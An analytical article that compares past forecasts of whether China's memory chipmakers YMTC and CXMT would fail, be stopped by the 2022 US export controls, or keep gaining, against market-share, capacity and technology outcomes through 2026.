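# Forecasts of YMTC and CXMT Memory Catch-Up Compared with Outcomes

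## The two companies, the three kinds of memory and the 2022 rules

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) are China's leading makers of memory chips. YMTC makes NAND flash, which keeps files when the power is off. CXMT makes DRAM, the fast working memory that a processor uses while it runs. Both companies were founded in 2016, when a few firms in South Korea, the United States and Japan supplied nearly all of the world's memory. Since then, some forecasters have expected the two firms to fail commercially, others have expected American export controls to stop them, and others have expected them to keep gaining. Judging those forecasts requires knowing how the industry measures progress in memory and exactly what the United States prohibited in October 2022.

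### How memory works and how the industry measures it

A NAND cell stores data as electric charge behind a layer of insulation, so it keeps the data when the power is off. Manufacturers used to add capacity by printing smaller cells side by side, then began stacking cells upward. According to SemiAnalysis' *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken*, an industry analysis, this 3D NAND first went on sale in 2013, and its makers have since raised density by about 30% a year by adding layers. To build it, one machine deposits alternating films of oxide and nitride, and another etches narrow holes down through the stack. Each hole becomes a vertical string of memory cells. Semiconductor Digest reported that such a hole in a 128-layer chip might be 100 nanometres wide and 5 to 6 micrometres deep, or 50 to 60 times its width. Etching these holes evenly across a whole wafer is the hard part of making 3D NAND.

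Companies therefore advertise their layer count, the number of memory-cell layers in the stack. This is a rough guide, because two chips with the same layer count can hold different amounts of data, depending on how tightly the makers space the holes and how many bits they store in each cell. Bit density, the gigabits stored per square millimetre of chip, accounts for all of this.

DRAM is much faster than NAND, but it stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks away. *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, CXMT's prospectus for its Shanghai share listing, defines DRAM as memory that needs periodic refreshing to keep its data. The main types of DRAM are DDR, for PCs and servers, and LPDDR, a low-power version for phones. DDR5 and LPDDR5 are recent generations.

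DRAM makers have mostly added density by shrinking the cells and packing them closer together. They measure progress in nodes, which are manufacturing generations named after an approximate feature size, such as 18 or 16 nanometres (nm), or given a label such as 1z or 1a. The feature is usually the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the chip's repeating pattern. Labels do not match exactly from firm to firm, so analysts also compare bit density. *Chinese memory vendors catching up quickly* (Brown, 2025) gave figures from the chip-analysis firm TechInsights for both Chinese companies. A CXMT DDR5 chip on a 16 nm node had 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre, and YMTC's newest NAND had more than 20. The NAND figure is more than eighty times higher because NAND stacks its cells and stores several bits in each, while DRAM does neither, so density is useful only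 for comparing chips of the same type.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM in a different package. The manufacturer thins finished DRAM dies (a die is a single chip cut from the wafer), joins them in a stack with vertical connections that run through the silicon, and places the stack beside an AI processor. The short, wide data path lets the processor read far more data per second than it could from ordinary memory modules. An HBM maker needs good DRAM and must stack it without damaging it. If a stack took eight bonding steps and each succeeded 95% of the time, only about 66% of the stacks would work.

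That percentage is a yield, the share of units made that work, and it matters for every kind of memory. Companies guard their yields more closely than any other figure, so outsiders mostly estimate them. The usual measure of a plant's size is wafers per month, the number of silicon discs it processes, regardless of how many working chips they produce. CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip measures 66.99 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 1,050 of these chips, ignoring waste at the edges, and each holds two gigabytes. The wafer gives about 1.7 terabytes of saleable memory at a yield of 80% and about 1.1 at 50%. Two plants that report the same number of wafers per month can therefore differ by that much or more in the memory they get from each wafer.

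Analysts measure market share in two ways. Bit share is a firm's share of all memory capacity shipped, and revenue share is its share of all memory sales by value.

### YMTC, CXMT and the firms they are chasing

Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese technology group, founded YMTC in 2016 with the Hubei provincial government and the state-owned China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, according to Nikkei Asia's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the company grew out of an existing chipmaker, Wuhan Xinxin Semiconductor Manufacturing. YMTC's main technical idea, Xtacking, is to make the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bond the two together, whereas a conventional design puts both on the same wafer. YMTC began mass production of 128-layer NAND in 2021 and of 232-layer NAND in 2022, so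 it was already making the kind of chip that the 2022 American rules, described below, were meant to restrict.

CXMT is based in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. Like YMTC, it designs its own chips and runs its own plants. Its prospectus lists investors including the second phase of the national chip fund, the Anhui provincial investment group and Hefei's city investment company, as well as private companies such as Alibaba and the Chinese chip designer GigaDevice. CXMT listed in Shanghai in July 2026, and YMTC's parent, CCSH, applied to list there in August.

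CXMT is trying to catch up with the three firms that dominate DRAM, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Those three also sell NAND, where YMTC competes with them and with Kioxia of Japan. According to data from the research firm Counterpoint, reported by Nikkei Asia, Samsung had about 25% of the NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix and its affiliate Solidigm had 22%, and Kioxia had about 14%.

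### What the October 2022 rules prohibited

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, introduced controls on chip technology going to China. The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation. Some of the rules covered AI chips and supercomputers. Those relevant to memory covered the equipment, parts and services that a chip plant needs.

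The legal text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It requires a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction if the exporter knows that the item will go into developing or producing chips at a plant in China that makes any of the following:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors (transistors whose channel rises above the surface of the silicon), or on a node of 16/14 nm or less;
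- NAND chips with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM chips on a node of 18 nm half-pitch or less.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of the same day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), describes the logic threshold a little more narrowly than the regulation does, as non-planar chips of 16 nm or 14 nm or below. The regulation covers logic chips that meet either criterion.

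The thresholds apply to what a plant makes. If a plant makes 128-layer NAND, an American supplier needs a licence to sell it anything for chipmaking, including spare parts and machines that would work just as well for 64 layers. None of the usual licence exceptions apply. An exporter who does not know what a Chinese plant makes also needs a licence for a long list of chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. Certain advanced machines need a licence for any destination in China, whatever the plant makes.

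A second provision bars "US persons", including American citizens wherever they work, from shipping an item to a covered plant, helping someone else ship it, or servicing it there without a licence, even if the item is foreign-made and outside US jurisdiction. An American engineer at a Japanese or Dutch equipment company therefore could not maintain that company's machine at a Chinese plant making 128-layer NAND without a licence. The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the controls on US persons on 12 October and the rest on 21 October.

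BIS reviews licence applications for Chinese-owned plants, including those of YMTC and CXMT, under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse them. It reviews applications case by case for plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, which covers the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix.

These provisions made it more expensive for Chinese firms to build and run memory plants, but did not prohibit them from making or selling memory. The rules did not cover foreign-made machines that contained no American technology and needed no American staff. Commerce has amended the rules since 2022.

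### YMTC's two listings, and CXMT's status

YMTC's own listings were separate decisions from the plant rules, though accounts of this period often confuse the two. On 7 October 2022, the same day as the plant rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put YMTC on its Unverified List, which covers foreign firms whose legitimacy as buyers US officials have been unable to check. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) named 31 Chinese organisations, including YMTC. The consequences are modest. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions for a listed firm, must report their shipments electronically, and must get a signed statement from the firm before sending goods that need no licence.

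The Entity List is far stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added YMTC and its Japanese subsidiary on 16 December 2022 through *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022). BIS cited a risk that YMTC would divert goods to companies already on the list, including the telecoms firm Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, and said the decision was unrelated to the unfinished checks behind the October listing. Suppliers now needed a licence to send YMTC any item subject to US export rules, even for a plant making chips below the thresholds, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. The same document applied an extra provision, covering certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, to the AI chip designer Cambricon but not to YMTC.

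Nikkei Asia dates YMTC's Entity List entry to October 2022, but that is when YMTC was added to the Unverified List. The date affects scoring because a forecast made in November 2022 took account of the plant rules but not the Entity List entry. When YMTC was added to the stricter Entity List, it held an estimated 5 to 6% of the global NAND market, the South China Morning Post reported.

Neither 2022 notice added CXMT to the Entity List, and indirect evidence suggests it was still off the list in late 2026. A June 2026 news story carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported that Commerce had considered adding CXMT more than a year earlier. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025. Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market*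 (2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 12 November 2026 asking for CXMT to be barred from the US market and denied American technology. That request would have made much less sense if CXMT were already listed.

CXMT is on a different list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of a defence law. It has been listed since January 2025 and is suing to be removed, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). YMTC is also on that list, and both companies stayed on it after the June 2026 update, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The list does not itself prohibit exports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026).

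The two firms have faced different restrictions since December 2022. An American supplier needs a licence for everything it sells to YMTC. The main constraint on CXMT is the plant rule, which depends on what each plant makes.

### What "catch-up" can mean

A forecast that a Chinese firm will or will not catch up can refer to several different events, and they need not happen together.

The earliest milestone is a first sale. Brown reported that TechInsights judged CXMT on this basis in early 2025. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had begun mass production of 16-gigabit DDR5 chips in 2021, so TechInsights put CXMT about three years behind. This comparison doesn't account for how many chips CXMT could make or at what yield.

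CXMT reported in its prospectus that it ranked fourth in the world by DRAM capacity, some way behind the top three. Caixin Global reported that YMTC's first two production phases could together make about 160,000 wafers a month in August 2026 and were running at full capacity.

Equal cost is even harder to check, because no memory maker publishes its cost per bit. Profits are a poor guide to how either company's costs compare with Samsung's. CXMT lost 7.1 billion yuan in 2024 despite its large capacity, and attributed its losses to research spending and depreciation on new plants. YMTC's parent earned more than twice as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, mostly because memory prices had surged.

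Counterpoint estimated that YMTC ranked third in NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, with 14% of the total, Caixin Global reported. YMTC ranked lower by revenue because it sold more for consumer devices and less of the expensive storage that data centres buy.

Catch-up also depends on the product. In September 2026 DigiTimes (2026) reported that CXMT had started mass production on its fifth-generation DRAM process, while a headline three days earlier called HBM "still the test" for China's memory makers.

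Many forecasts combine several of these tests. *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022), which the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce published on the day YMTC's Entity List entry took effect, is one example. TrendForce had once expected YMTC's output, measured in bits, to grow 60% in 2023, but had cut that to 18% and now forecast a 7% fall. It also expected YMTC to struggle with yield on its 128-layer and 232-layer chips and to lose cost competitiveness and market share, and it saw a risk that the company would leave the 3D NAND market by 2024. The output forecast could prove correct even if YMTC were still selling 3D NAND two years later.

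## The view that Chinese memory makers would fail or be stopped

TrendForce's warning that YMTC might leave 3D NAND by 2024 followed at least five years of similar predictions about Chinese memory makers. These predictions rest on two separate arguments, and evidence against one does little to weaken the other. The scale argument is that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have so much more money and experience that a newcomer would fail commercially even if it could buy any machine it wanted. The equipment argument is that a memory maker that loses access to American machines and engineers will stop improving, however much money the Chinese state gives it.

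### The scale argument

Memory chips of the same type are largely interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price, and a maker's survival depends on its cost per bit. Newer machines, bigger plants and better yields lower that cost, but all three require heavy spending.

*Will Samsung's 2017 semi capex deliver knockout blow to competition?* (2017), a bulletin from the market-research firm IC Insights, applied this reasoning to China before either YMTC or CXMT was a serious competitor. Samsung had spent $11.3 billion on chip plants and equipment in 2016 and planned to spend $26 billion in 2017, including $14 billion on 3D NAND and $7 billion on DRAM. IC Insights expected rivals to respond by expanding, leaving too much 3D NAND capacity. It thought Samsung's spending would "just about kill any hopes" Chinese firms had of becoming significant in either kind of memory, except for a start-up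 that formed a joint venture with a large existing memory supplier.

By June 2019 CXMT was preparing its first DRAM samples, and some reports claimed that China would match the leading memory makers within three to five years. IC Insights' *Can We Believe The Hype About China’s Domestic IC Production Plans?* (2019) disagreed completely. It put CXMT's capital budget at about $1.5 billion a year, compared with a combined $46.2 billion for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in 2018. CXMT had a few thousand employees, while Micron and SK Hynix each had more than 30,000 and Samsung's memory division had an estimated 40,000 or more. IC Insights was "extremely skeptical" that China could build a competitive memory industry of its own "even over the next 10 years", or come anywhere close to meeting the country's demand for memory. Memory made up 41% of China's $155.1 billion chip market in 2018, or about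 $64 billion.

IC Insights expected non-memory chips to be even harder for Chinese firms, which it thought would need decades to become competitive in them. China had no major maker of analog chips, microcontrollers or server processors, and foreign firms with decades of experience dominated those markets. Non-memory chips are a broader category than the advanced logic chips that the 2022 rules covered, so the forecast applies only loosely to advanced logic.

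The scale argument has four premises, and a different observation would refute each:

1. The leaders will keep outspending the newcomers by a wide margin. Chinese capital spending close to that of one of the leading firms would refute this.
2. A maker that spends less will have higher costs, and high costs will drive it out. A Chinese maker that kept expanding through heavy losses would refute the second half.
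3. Making competitive memory takes tens of thousands of experienced staff. A much smaller workforce mass-producing the leaders' current type of chip would refute this.
4. A newcomer can't get the necessary know-how without an established memory maker as a partner. A Chinese firm that won a large market share without one would refute this.

The ratio of about 30 to 1 overstates the spending gap. The $46.2 billion covered three companies, so the average was about $15 billion, or ten times CXMT's budget, and it probably included much more than DRAM. The DRAM portion of the $26 billion that Samsung planned to spend in 2017 was less than five times what CXMT was spending in 2019. In NAND, YMTC's capital spending matched that of Micron, the smallest of the three leaders, in 2022, according to Clarke's *China is not backing down on memory, says Yole*, a trade-press summary of research by the market-research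 firm Yole Group.

State ownership also makes high costs less likely to lead to failure. CXMT made a heavy loss in 2024 but still listed in Shanghai two years later. IC Insights' reasoning applies best to a company whose owners want a return within a few years.

VerWey (2019) made the staffing argument more fully in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, writing in a personal capacity while working at the US International Trade Commission. Chip engineers learn which process steps work by making chips, so a country with few experienced engineers learns slowly and gets little from the foreign technology it buys. VerWey cited an estimate that China's chip industry would need 700,000 workers by 2020 and had only 300,000. In the abstract, VerWey predicted that China's plans would "not achieve their desired success" because of the shortage of skilled people and intense foreign competition.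 VerWey was more optimistic in the conclusion, writing that China had the planning, motivation and funding to ensure that its industry "eventually catches up". Neither statement has a date, so the paper is hard to score as a forecast of failure.

VerWey's history of the industry counts against the scale argument, because newcomers have taken the DRAM market from bigger, more experienced leaders at least once, and arguably twice. Between 1978 and 1986, Japanese firms' share of the market rose from less than 30% to nearly 75%, while American firms' share fell from 70% to 20%. South Korean firms then kept investing through the 1985 recession and picked up demand that Japanese firms left when they cut production under a trade agreement with the United States. However, the Japanese firms had licensed American technology, which gives some support to IC Insights' point about partners.

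IC Insights' ten-year forecast runs until June 2029, and the firm never defined "competitive". Its rejection of the three-to-five-year claim has held up, since TechInsights still put CXMT about three years behind on DDR5 in early 2025. Its broader doubt looks much weaker now that CXMT has taken 10% of world DRAM revenue (TechNode, *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2*, 2026) and YMTC has reached 16% of NAND bits (Choi, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, 2026). On the separate doubt about China meeting its own needs, Yole Group estimated in spring 2023 that the country was still less than 15% self-sufficient in memory.

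### The equipment argument before 2022

The equipment argument had a precedent in Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit, a state-backed DRAM start-up that the US Commerce Department put on the Entity List in October 2018. The department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) described the company as close to completing substantial DRAM capacity, probably with American technology.

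Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) described how foreign suppliers left Jinhua's $6 billion plant after the ban. Jinhua had a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month and was within months of a deadline to start full-scale production of about 60,000. Staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the ban, and two other American suppliers, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor, recalled their engineers. The Dutch lithography machine maker ASML pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second line. Jinhua's Taiwanese development partner, UMC, suspended its research for the project.

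Forecasters soon extended the lesson to other Chinese firms. Linley Gwennap, a chip analyst, told Reuters that it was "pretty much impossible to build a leading-edge fab" without machines from these American suppliers, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*. Bloomberg quoted a November 2018 note by analysts at Samsung Securities, a brokerage in the same business group as Samsung's chip division. They wrote that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and "Hefei", meaning CXMT, to "be forced out of the market". The note gave no date for the exit, and the consensus it reported was badly wrong about CXMT.

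Jinhua's case was also a poor guide to what would happen to YMTC four years later. Jinhua lost its suppliers and its development partner in the same week, while it was still installing machines. When the US added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, YMTC was already running a large plant and making two recent generations of NAND.

### The forecasts of October and November 2022

The October 2022 rules revived the argument. SemiAnalysis' *2022 NAND Process Technology Comparison*, written while the ban was still only a possibility, said it "would sink YMTC's future expansions". It explained that many of the productivity gains in 3D NAND had come from new or upgraded Lam Research machines, so a maker without them would fall behind on cost.

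TrendForce's *U.S. Department of Commerce Again Imposes Restrictions on China* predicted that the rules would "greatly restrict or delay" DRAM development in China. CXMT had been moving from a 19 nm process to a 17 nm one since the second quarter of 2022, which would take it past the rules' 18 nm threshold. It had hurried to buy machines before the ban, but TrendForce judged that it still did not have enough and expected its new plants to have trouble getting more. The forecast is hard to refute because TrendForce did not say how long a delay it expected. CXMT was selling DDR5 made on a 16 nm node by early 2025, so the rules had not stopped it from crossing the threshold, but they may have slowed it.

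The loss of staff was the other concern. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) appeared on 4 November, after several of YMTC's core engineers with American citizenship had resigned because of the ban on unlicensed work by US persons. Simon Yang, chief executive since 2016, had stepped down just before the rules came out. TrendForce credited American staff with a key role in YMTC's rise from 32 layers in 2018, when the leaders were selling 92 or 96, to 232 layers in 2022. If shortages of talent and equipment kept YMTC from making chips above 128 layers, TrendForce wrote, its efforts to catch up would "come to nothing". Continued production at 232 layers would show that this condition had not been met.

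### TrendForce's December 2022 chain of reasoning

TrendForce made the most detailed version of the equipment argument in its Entity List forecast of 16 December. It argued step by step that losing suppliers could lead to an exit from the market, and different evidence would refute each step.

| Step in TrendForce's reasoning | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| YMTC will struggle to get American parts, machines and technical support | The US grants licences, or YMTC finds substitutes that work as well |
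| Without that support, YMTC will struggle to raise yields at 128 and 232 layers | YMTC discloses high yields, or sells 232-layer chips in volume at a profit when prices are normal |
| Its output in bits falls 7% in 2023 | Output in 2023 is equal to or higher than in 2022 |
| Its technology stagnates while rivals move to 200 layers or more, and perhaps close to 300, by 2024 | YMTC ships a newer generation with higher bit density, or rivals are late |
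| Its costs become uncompetitive and its market share shrinks | Its share of bits holds steady or rises |
| It may leave the 3D NAND market by 2024 | It is still selling 3D NAND in 2025 |

The 2023 output forecast is the easiest of these to check, and TrendForce changed it twice within a few months. It first predicted that YMTC's output would grow 60% that year, then 18%, and then that it would fall 7%. Blocks and Files, a storage-industry news site, linked the first cut to YMTC's place on the Unverified List, while Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted YMTC May Soon Be Forced to Abandon 3D NAND* linked it to the October equipment controls. Both measures came out on the same day, so the revision can't show which mattered more.

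The memory market was also in a slump. TrendForce's *Supply-side Inventory Proves Difficult to Dump as Demand Weakens Rapidly* (3 October 2022) reported that NAND prices had fallen close to cash cost. Micron was cutting production, and Kioxia planned to reduce its use of NAND capacity by 30%. Blocks and Files reported that TrendForce lowered its forecast of world NAND bit growth in 2023 from 32.1% to 20.2% between August and December. If YMTC had 5 to 6% of the market, the cut in the forecast for YMTC would explain only 3 or 4 points of the nearly 12-point drop. Most of the rest presumably came from other producers, which faced no such sanctions. A fall in YMTC's output in 2023 would therefore be weak evidence for the equipment argument unless its rivals had done much better.

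TrendForce's wafer forecasts are hard to reconcile with its final forecast of a 7% fall in YMTC's total bits. Clarke reports in *YMTC could be out of 3D-NAND by 2024, says TrendForce* that the firm expected YMTC to make 105,000 wafers in 2022 (almost certainly per month) and had cut its 2023 forecast from 145,000 to 130,000, which is still a 24% rise on 2022. Each wafer would therefore have to yield about 25% fewer bits, even though YMTC was moving to a chip with more layers. TrendForce may have expected very low yields. More likely, the wafer figure dates from the earlier revision, since it fits bit growth of 18% much better, or it describes capacity at the end of the year.

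The loss of potential foreign customers was a separate reason to expect YMTC to fail. YMTC had been sending solid-state drives to foreign companies for testing and hoped to enter their supply chains in 2023. TrendForce reported that by December 2022 a US smartphone brand had held off buying from YMTC and PC makers had paused their testing. Clarke identified the phone brand as Apple. TrendForce concluded that YMTC would probably be able to sell only in mainland China.

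Even without any foreign customers, YMTC could have grown several times over, provided that Chinese buyers switched to it. Its share of the world market was very small, and Yole Group estimated that Chinese companies bought more than 30% of the NAND and DRAM made by the global manufacturers.

TrendForce warned that YMTC risked leaving the market, but gave no probability and said YMTC might avoid this by getting off the Entity List. It also suggested that YMTC could return to older 2D NAND or make logic chips on mature processes. YMTC was still in the market in late 2026, but a warning of a risk is consistent with almost any outcome. The predictions about output and market share are better tests.

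### Whether YMTC could replace its suppliers

Yole Group's assessment in spring 2023 was similar to TrendForce's but less drastic. It expected YMTC to be stuck at 115,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, with its technology roadmap on hold, and CXMT's roadmap to slow significantly. Clarke's summary of Yole's research was harsher, suggesting that CXMT might find it impossible to reach the 1y and 1z nodes, roughly 17 nm and 16 nm. CXMT's 16 nm DDR5 is evidence against that suggestion. YMTC's capacity of about 160,000 wafers a month in August 2026 was well above the range Yole expected.

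Yole also identified the assumption on which the equipment argument depends, that Chinese firms could not replace American suppliers in time. YMTC had raised about $7 billion from state-backed investors and placed important orders with Naura, a Chinese maker of etching and deposition machines. Naura had also kept supplying Jinhua in 2018, but that had not saved Jinhua's expansion. By the time of YMTC's orders, though, Chinese toolmakers' combined sales had risen almost tenfold in six or seven years, according to Clarke. Yole said only that Naura's tools "could help mitigate" the loss of Lam Research and Applied Materials.

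Japanese and Dutch machines were the other possible substitute for American equipment. In December 2022 TrendForce thought Japan and the Netherlands would probably join the American controls and stop selling immersion DUV lithography machines to Chinese customers, but they had not yet done so. Its forecast of stagnation therefore assumed that YMTC could not replace the missing American equipment with Japanese and Dutch machines while suppliers were still free to sell them.

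## The view that they would keep gaining, at least in ordinary memory

Other forecasters expected the Chinese memory makers to keep growing, but at different rates. Confident forecasters extrapolated from announced plants or recent growth rates and predicted that within a few years a Chinese firm would have 15% of the world DRAM market or make the best NAND in the world. Cautious ones expected Chinese firms to win sales in standard products such as DDR5 and LPDDR5 but to stay about three years behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron on the newest technology. Some firms changed their forecasts, including TrendForce, which made one of the most optimistic predictions in 2018 but warned in 2022 that YMTC might leave the market.

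### Forecasts of fast growth

TrendForce's memory-research division, DRAMeXchange, published *The Three Major Chinese Memory Companies Arrange Trial Production* on 19 April 2018. DRAMeXchange expected YMTC and two DRAM start-ups, JHICC (the Fujian Jinhua company described above) and Innotron (an earlier name for CXMT), to begin mass production in the first half of 2019. It forecast that JHICC and Innotron would together have capacity for 250,000 wafers a month in 2020-2021, enough for some influence over the world DRAM market, but added that newcomers might fall behind schedule.

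The forecast start date was nearly right, since CXMT launched its first 8-gigabit DDR4 chip in September 2019, according to the draft prospectus that CXMT (2025) filed in December of that year. The capacity forecast was far too high. Media estimates collected in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker could grab 15% of market in the coming years* put CXMT at 70,000 wafers a month in 2022, 120,000 in 2023 and 200,000 in 2024. CXMT seems to have passed 250,000 on its own during 2025, about four years later than forecast.

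JHICC's collapse explains only part of the miss, and most of the error came from expecting CXMT to expand faster than it did. JHICC had planned to make only 60,000 wafers a month, using a 32 nm process, according to *US ban set to thwart Chinese DRAM entry* (Clarke, 2018). Even if it had met that plan, the two firms would have made only about 130,000 wafers a month in 2022, roughly half of what DRAMeXchange had forecast for 2021.

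JHICC's case shows a risk that forecasts based on building schedules leave out. The U.S. Department of Commerce cited JHICC's coming output as a reason for putting it on the Entity List in 2018. Shilov (2018), in *U.S. Government Indicts Chinese DRAM Maker JHICC on Industrial Espionage*, reported that the department saw a threat to Micron's long-term viability, and that the Justice Department had indicted JHICC, its partner UMC and several individuals for allegedly stealing Micron's technology. JHICC's progress towards volume production therefore helped cause the ban that stopped it. DRAMeXchange had warned of intellectual property risks in April, but for Innotron, which it thought might be safer selling only in China at first.

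JHICC stayed in business, and according to media reports in November 2024, it and CXMT were selling DDR4 at half the usual price. But its large plant was delayed. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* summarised a model by the investment-research firm Citrini Research, which expected the plant's first 60,000-wafer phase to receive its equipment by the end of 2026, eight years after the listing. Citrini also reported that the Chinese government was pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with JHICC and two other firms.

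In late 2024 Gou Jiazhang, general manager of Silicon Motion, which designs controller chips for solid-state drives, made a bolder forecast about market share. Speaking at a charity event in Taipei, Gou said that CXMT had held less than 2% of the DRAM market about three years earlier, would reach 10% in 2024 and could reach as much as 15% by late 2025. Tom's Hardware did not say whether Gou meant bits or revenue, but the forecast fails on both:

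- By bits, Counterpoint put CXMT at 6% in 2024. Morningstar's *An analysis of CXMT's prospects ahead of its IPO* put it at 9% in 2025, and so did Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis report.
- By revenue, the research firm Omdia put it at 7.67% in the fourth quarter of 2025, a figure that Liao, in *CXMT IPO*, took from CXMT's updated prospectus.

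Since 15% was an upper limit, a lower result doesn't strictly refute it. Gou gave the 10% figure for 2024 when the year was nearly over, so its error can't be excused in the same way.

Forecasters who counted wafers would have overestimated CXMT's share in this way. Wang and colleagues estimated that CXMT had 11 to 13% of the world's DRAM capacity in 2025, measured in wafers, but only 9% of the bits. It is unclear whether Gou reasoned from wafers, but Tom's Hardware did infer a large gain in share from the wafer figures, assuming reasonable yields.

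The boldest forecast for YMTC came from TechInsights, which wrote in late 2022 that at its current rate of innovation YMTC would be the "uncontested global NAND Flash technology leader before 2030", according to Pan in *China's top memory chip maker YMTC takes latest step*. TechInsights had found a 232-layer YMTC chip, the first on the market with more than 200 layers, in a solid-state drive from the camera maker Hikvision. The forecast has three years left and is about technology, so YMTC's gains in market share can't settle it. It also assumes that YMTC keeps up its rate of innovation, so if the forecast fails, TechInsights could point to the US putting YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022.

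### Forecasts of growth with a lasting gap

TechInsights was more cautious about DRAM. Its early-2025 estimate put CXMT about three years behind the leaders in DDR5. Counterpoint also became more cautious. In January 2025 it expected CXMT to make 31 billion gigabits of DRAM that year, about double the 15 billion of 2024. By May it had cut this to 22 billion, still a rise of nearly half. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 11*, Hwang (2025), a research director at Counterpoint, explained that CXMT was having trouble with high-k metal gates, transistor materials that make a chip's control circuits faster and less leaky. Hwang now expected CXMT to have 7.5% of the world's DRAM bits in the fourth quarter of 2025, while some others expected more than 10%.

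Counterpoint's own January forecast had implied more than 10% of the market. If 15 billion gigabits was 6% of the market in 2024, the whole market was about 250 billion gigabits. Output of 31 billion gigabits would have been 12% of that, and still just above 10% if the market had grown by a fifth.

Hwang's 7.5% forecast is close to Omdia's 7.67% for the same quarter only by coincidence, because Hwang was forecasting share of bits, while CXMT's December filing calculated its Omdia share from sales. Against the estimates of 9% of bits for 2025 as a whole, the forecast was at least 1.5 points too low. However, Counterpoint's own estimates seem to run lower than the others. They put CXMT at 6% in the first quarter of 2025 and roughly 9% in mid-2026, and a steady rise between those dates would give about 7.8% at the end of 2025. Hwang's forecast is best judged as somewhere between correct and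 slightly too low, and it was much closer than Gou's.

Since then, CXMT's bit share has risen slowly while its revenue share has risen much faster. *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (Park, 2026) reports that Counterpoint's estimate of CXMT's revenue share went from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10% in the second. TrendForce (2026) put the first-quarter share at 7.6%. Most of the increase came from higher prices. Wang and colleagues estimated that in the first quarter of 2026 CXMT shipped only 11% more bits than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose by about 57%. Comparing a 2024 forecast of bit share with the 10% revenue figure would therefore make the forecast look more accurate than the evidence supports.

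Estimates of CXMT's share also vary. In early August, *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen, 2026) reported a Counterpoint estimate of 7% for the second quarter of 2026. A month later, Counterpoint's figure for the same quarter was 10%. The two figures may not measure share the same way. If they do, the revision is bigger than the whole gain in bit share that Counterpoint expects CXMT to make by 2028.

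The cautious forecasters also expected the technology gap to last, and so far it has. Morningstar judged in mid-2026 that CXMT was three to four years behind, no closer than TechInsights had estimated in early 2025. Morningstar expected CXMT to keep the gap from growing but not to close it much further, mainly because the company cannot buy EUV lithography machines. But Morningstar also estimated that the gap had once been six to nine years, so eighteen months of stability is not much evidence that the current gap is permanent.

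### The forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Several forecasts made in 2026 are for dates that have not yet arrived. The most detailed are from Counterpoint Research (2026) and SemiAnalysis. *CXMT projected to further soar as it narrows gap with Samsung* (Liu, 2026) reported estimates from the bank Nomura, and *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026) reported estimates from Morgan Stanley.

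| Forecaster | CXMT's capacity (wafers per month) | CXMT's share |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint, July 2026 | 420,000 by 2027 | 11% of bits and 9% of revenue by 2028 |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | 350,000 at end of 2026; 420,000 at end of 2027; 500,000 at end of 2028 | 12% of bits in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, reported November 2026 | 500,000 by 2028 | About 15% of world wafer capacity by 2028 |
| Nomura, July 2026 | 350,000 at end of 2026; 550,000 at end of 2028 | 18% at end of 2028 (bits or revenue not specified) |
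| Citrini, 2026 | 350,000 at end of 2026; 950,000 in 2030 | None given |

The forecasters largely agree about capacity up to 2027. Their forecasts can first be checked at the end of 2026, when Morningstar expects 325,000 wafers a month and most of the others expect 350,000. TrendForce's *CXMT* (2025) also forecast that CXMT's output in bits would grow faster in 2026 than any other supplier's.

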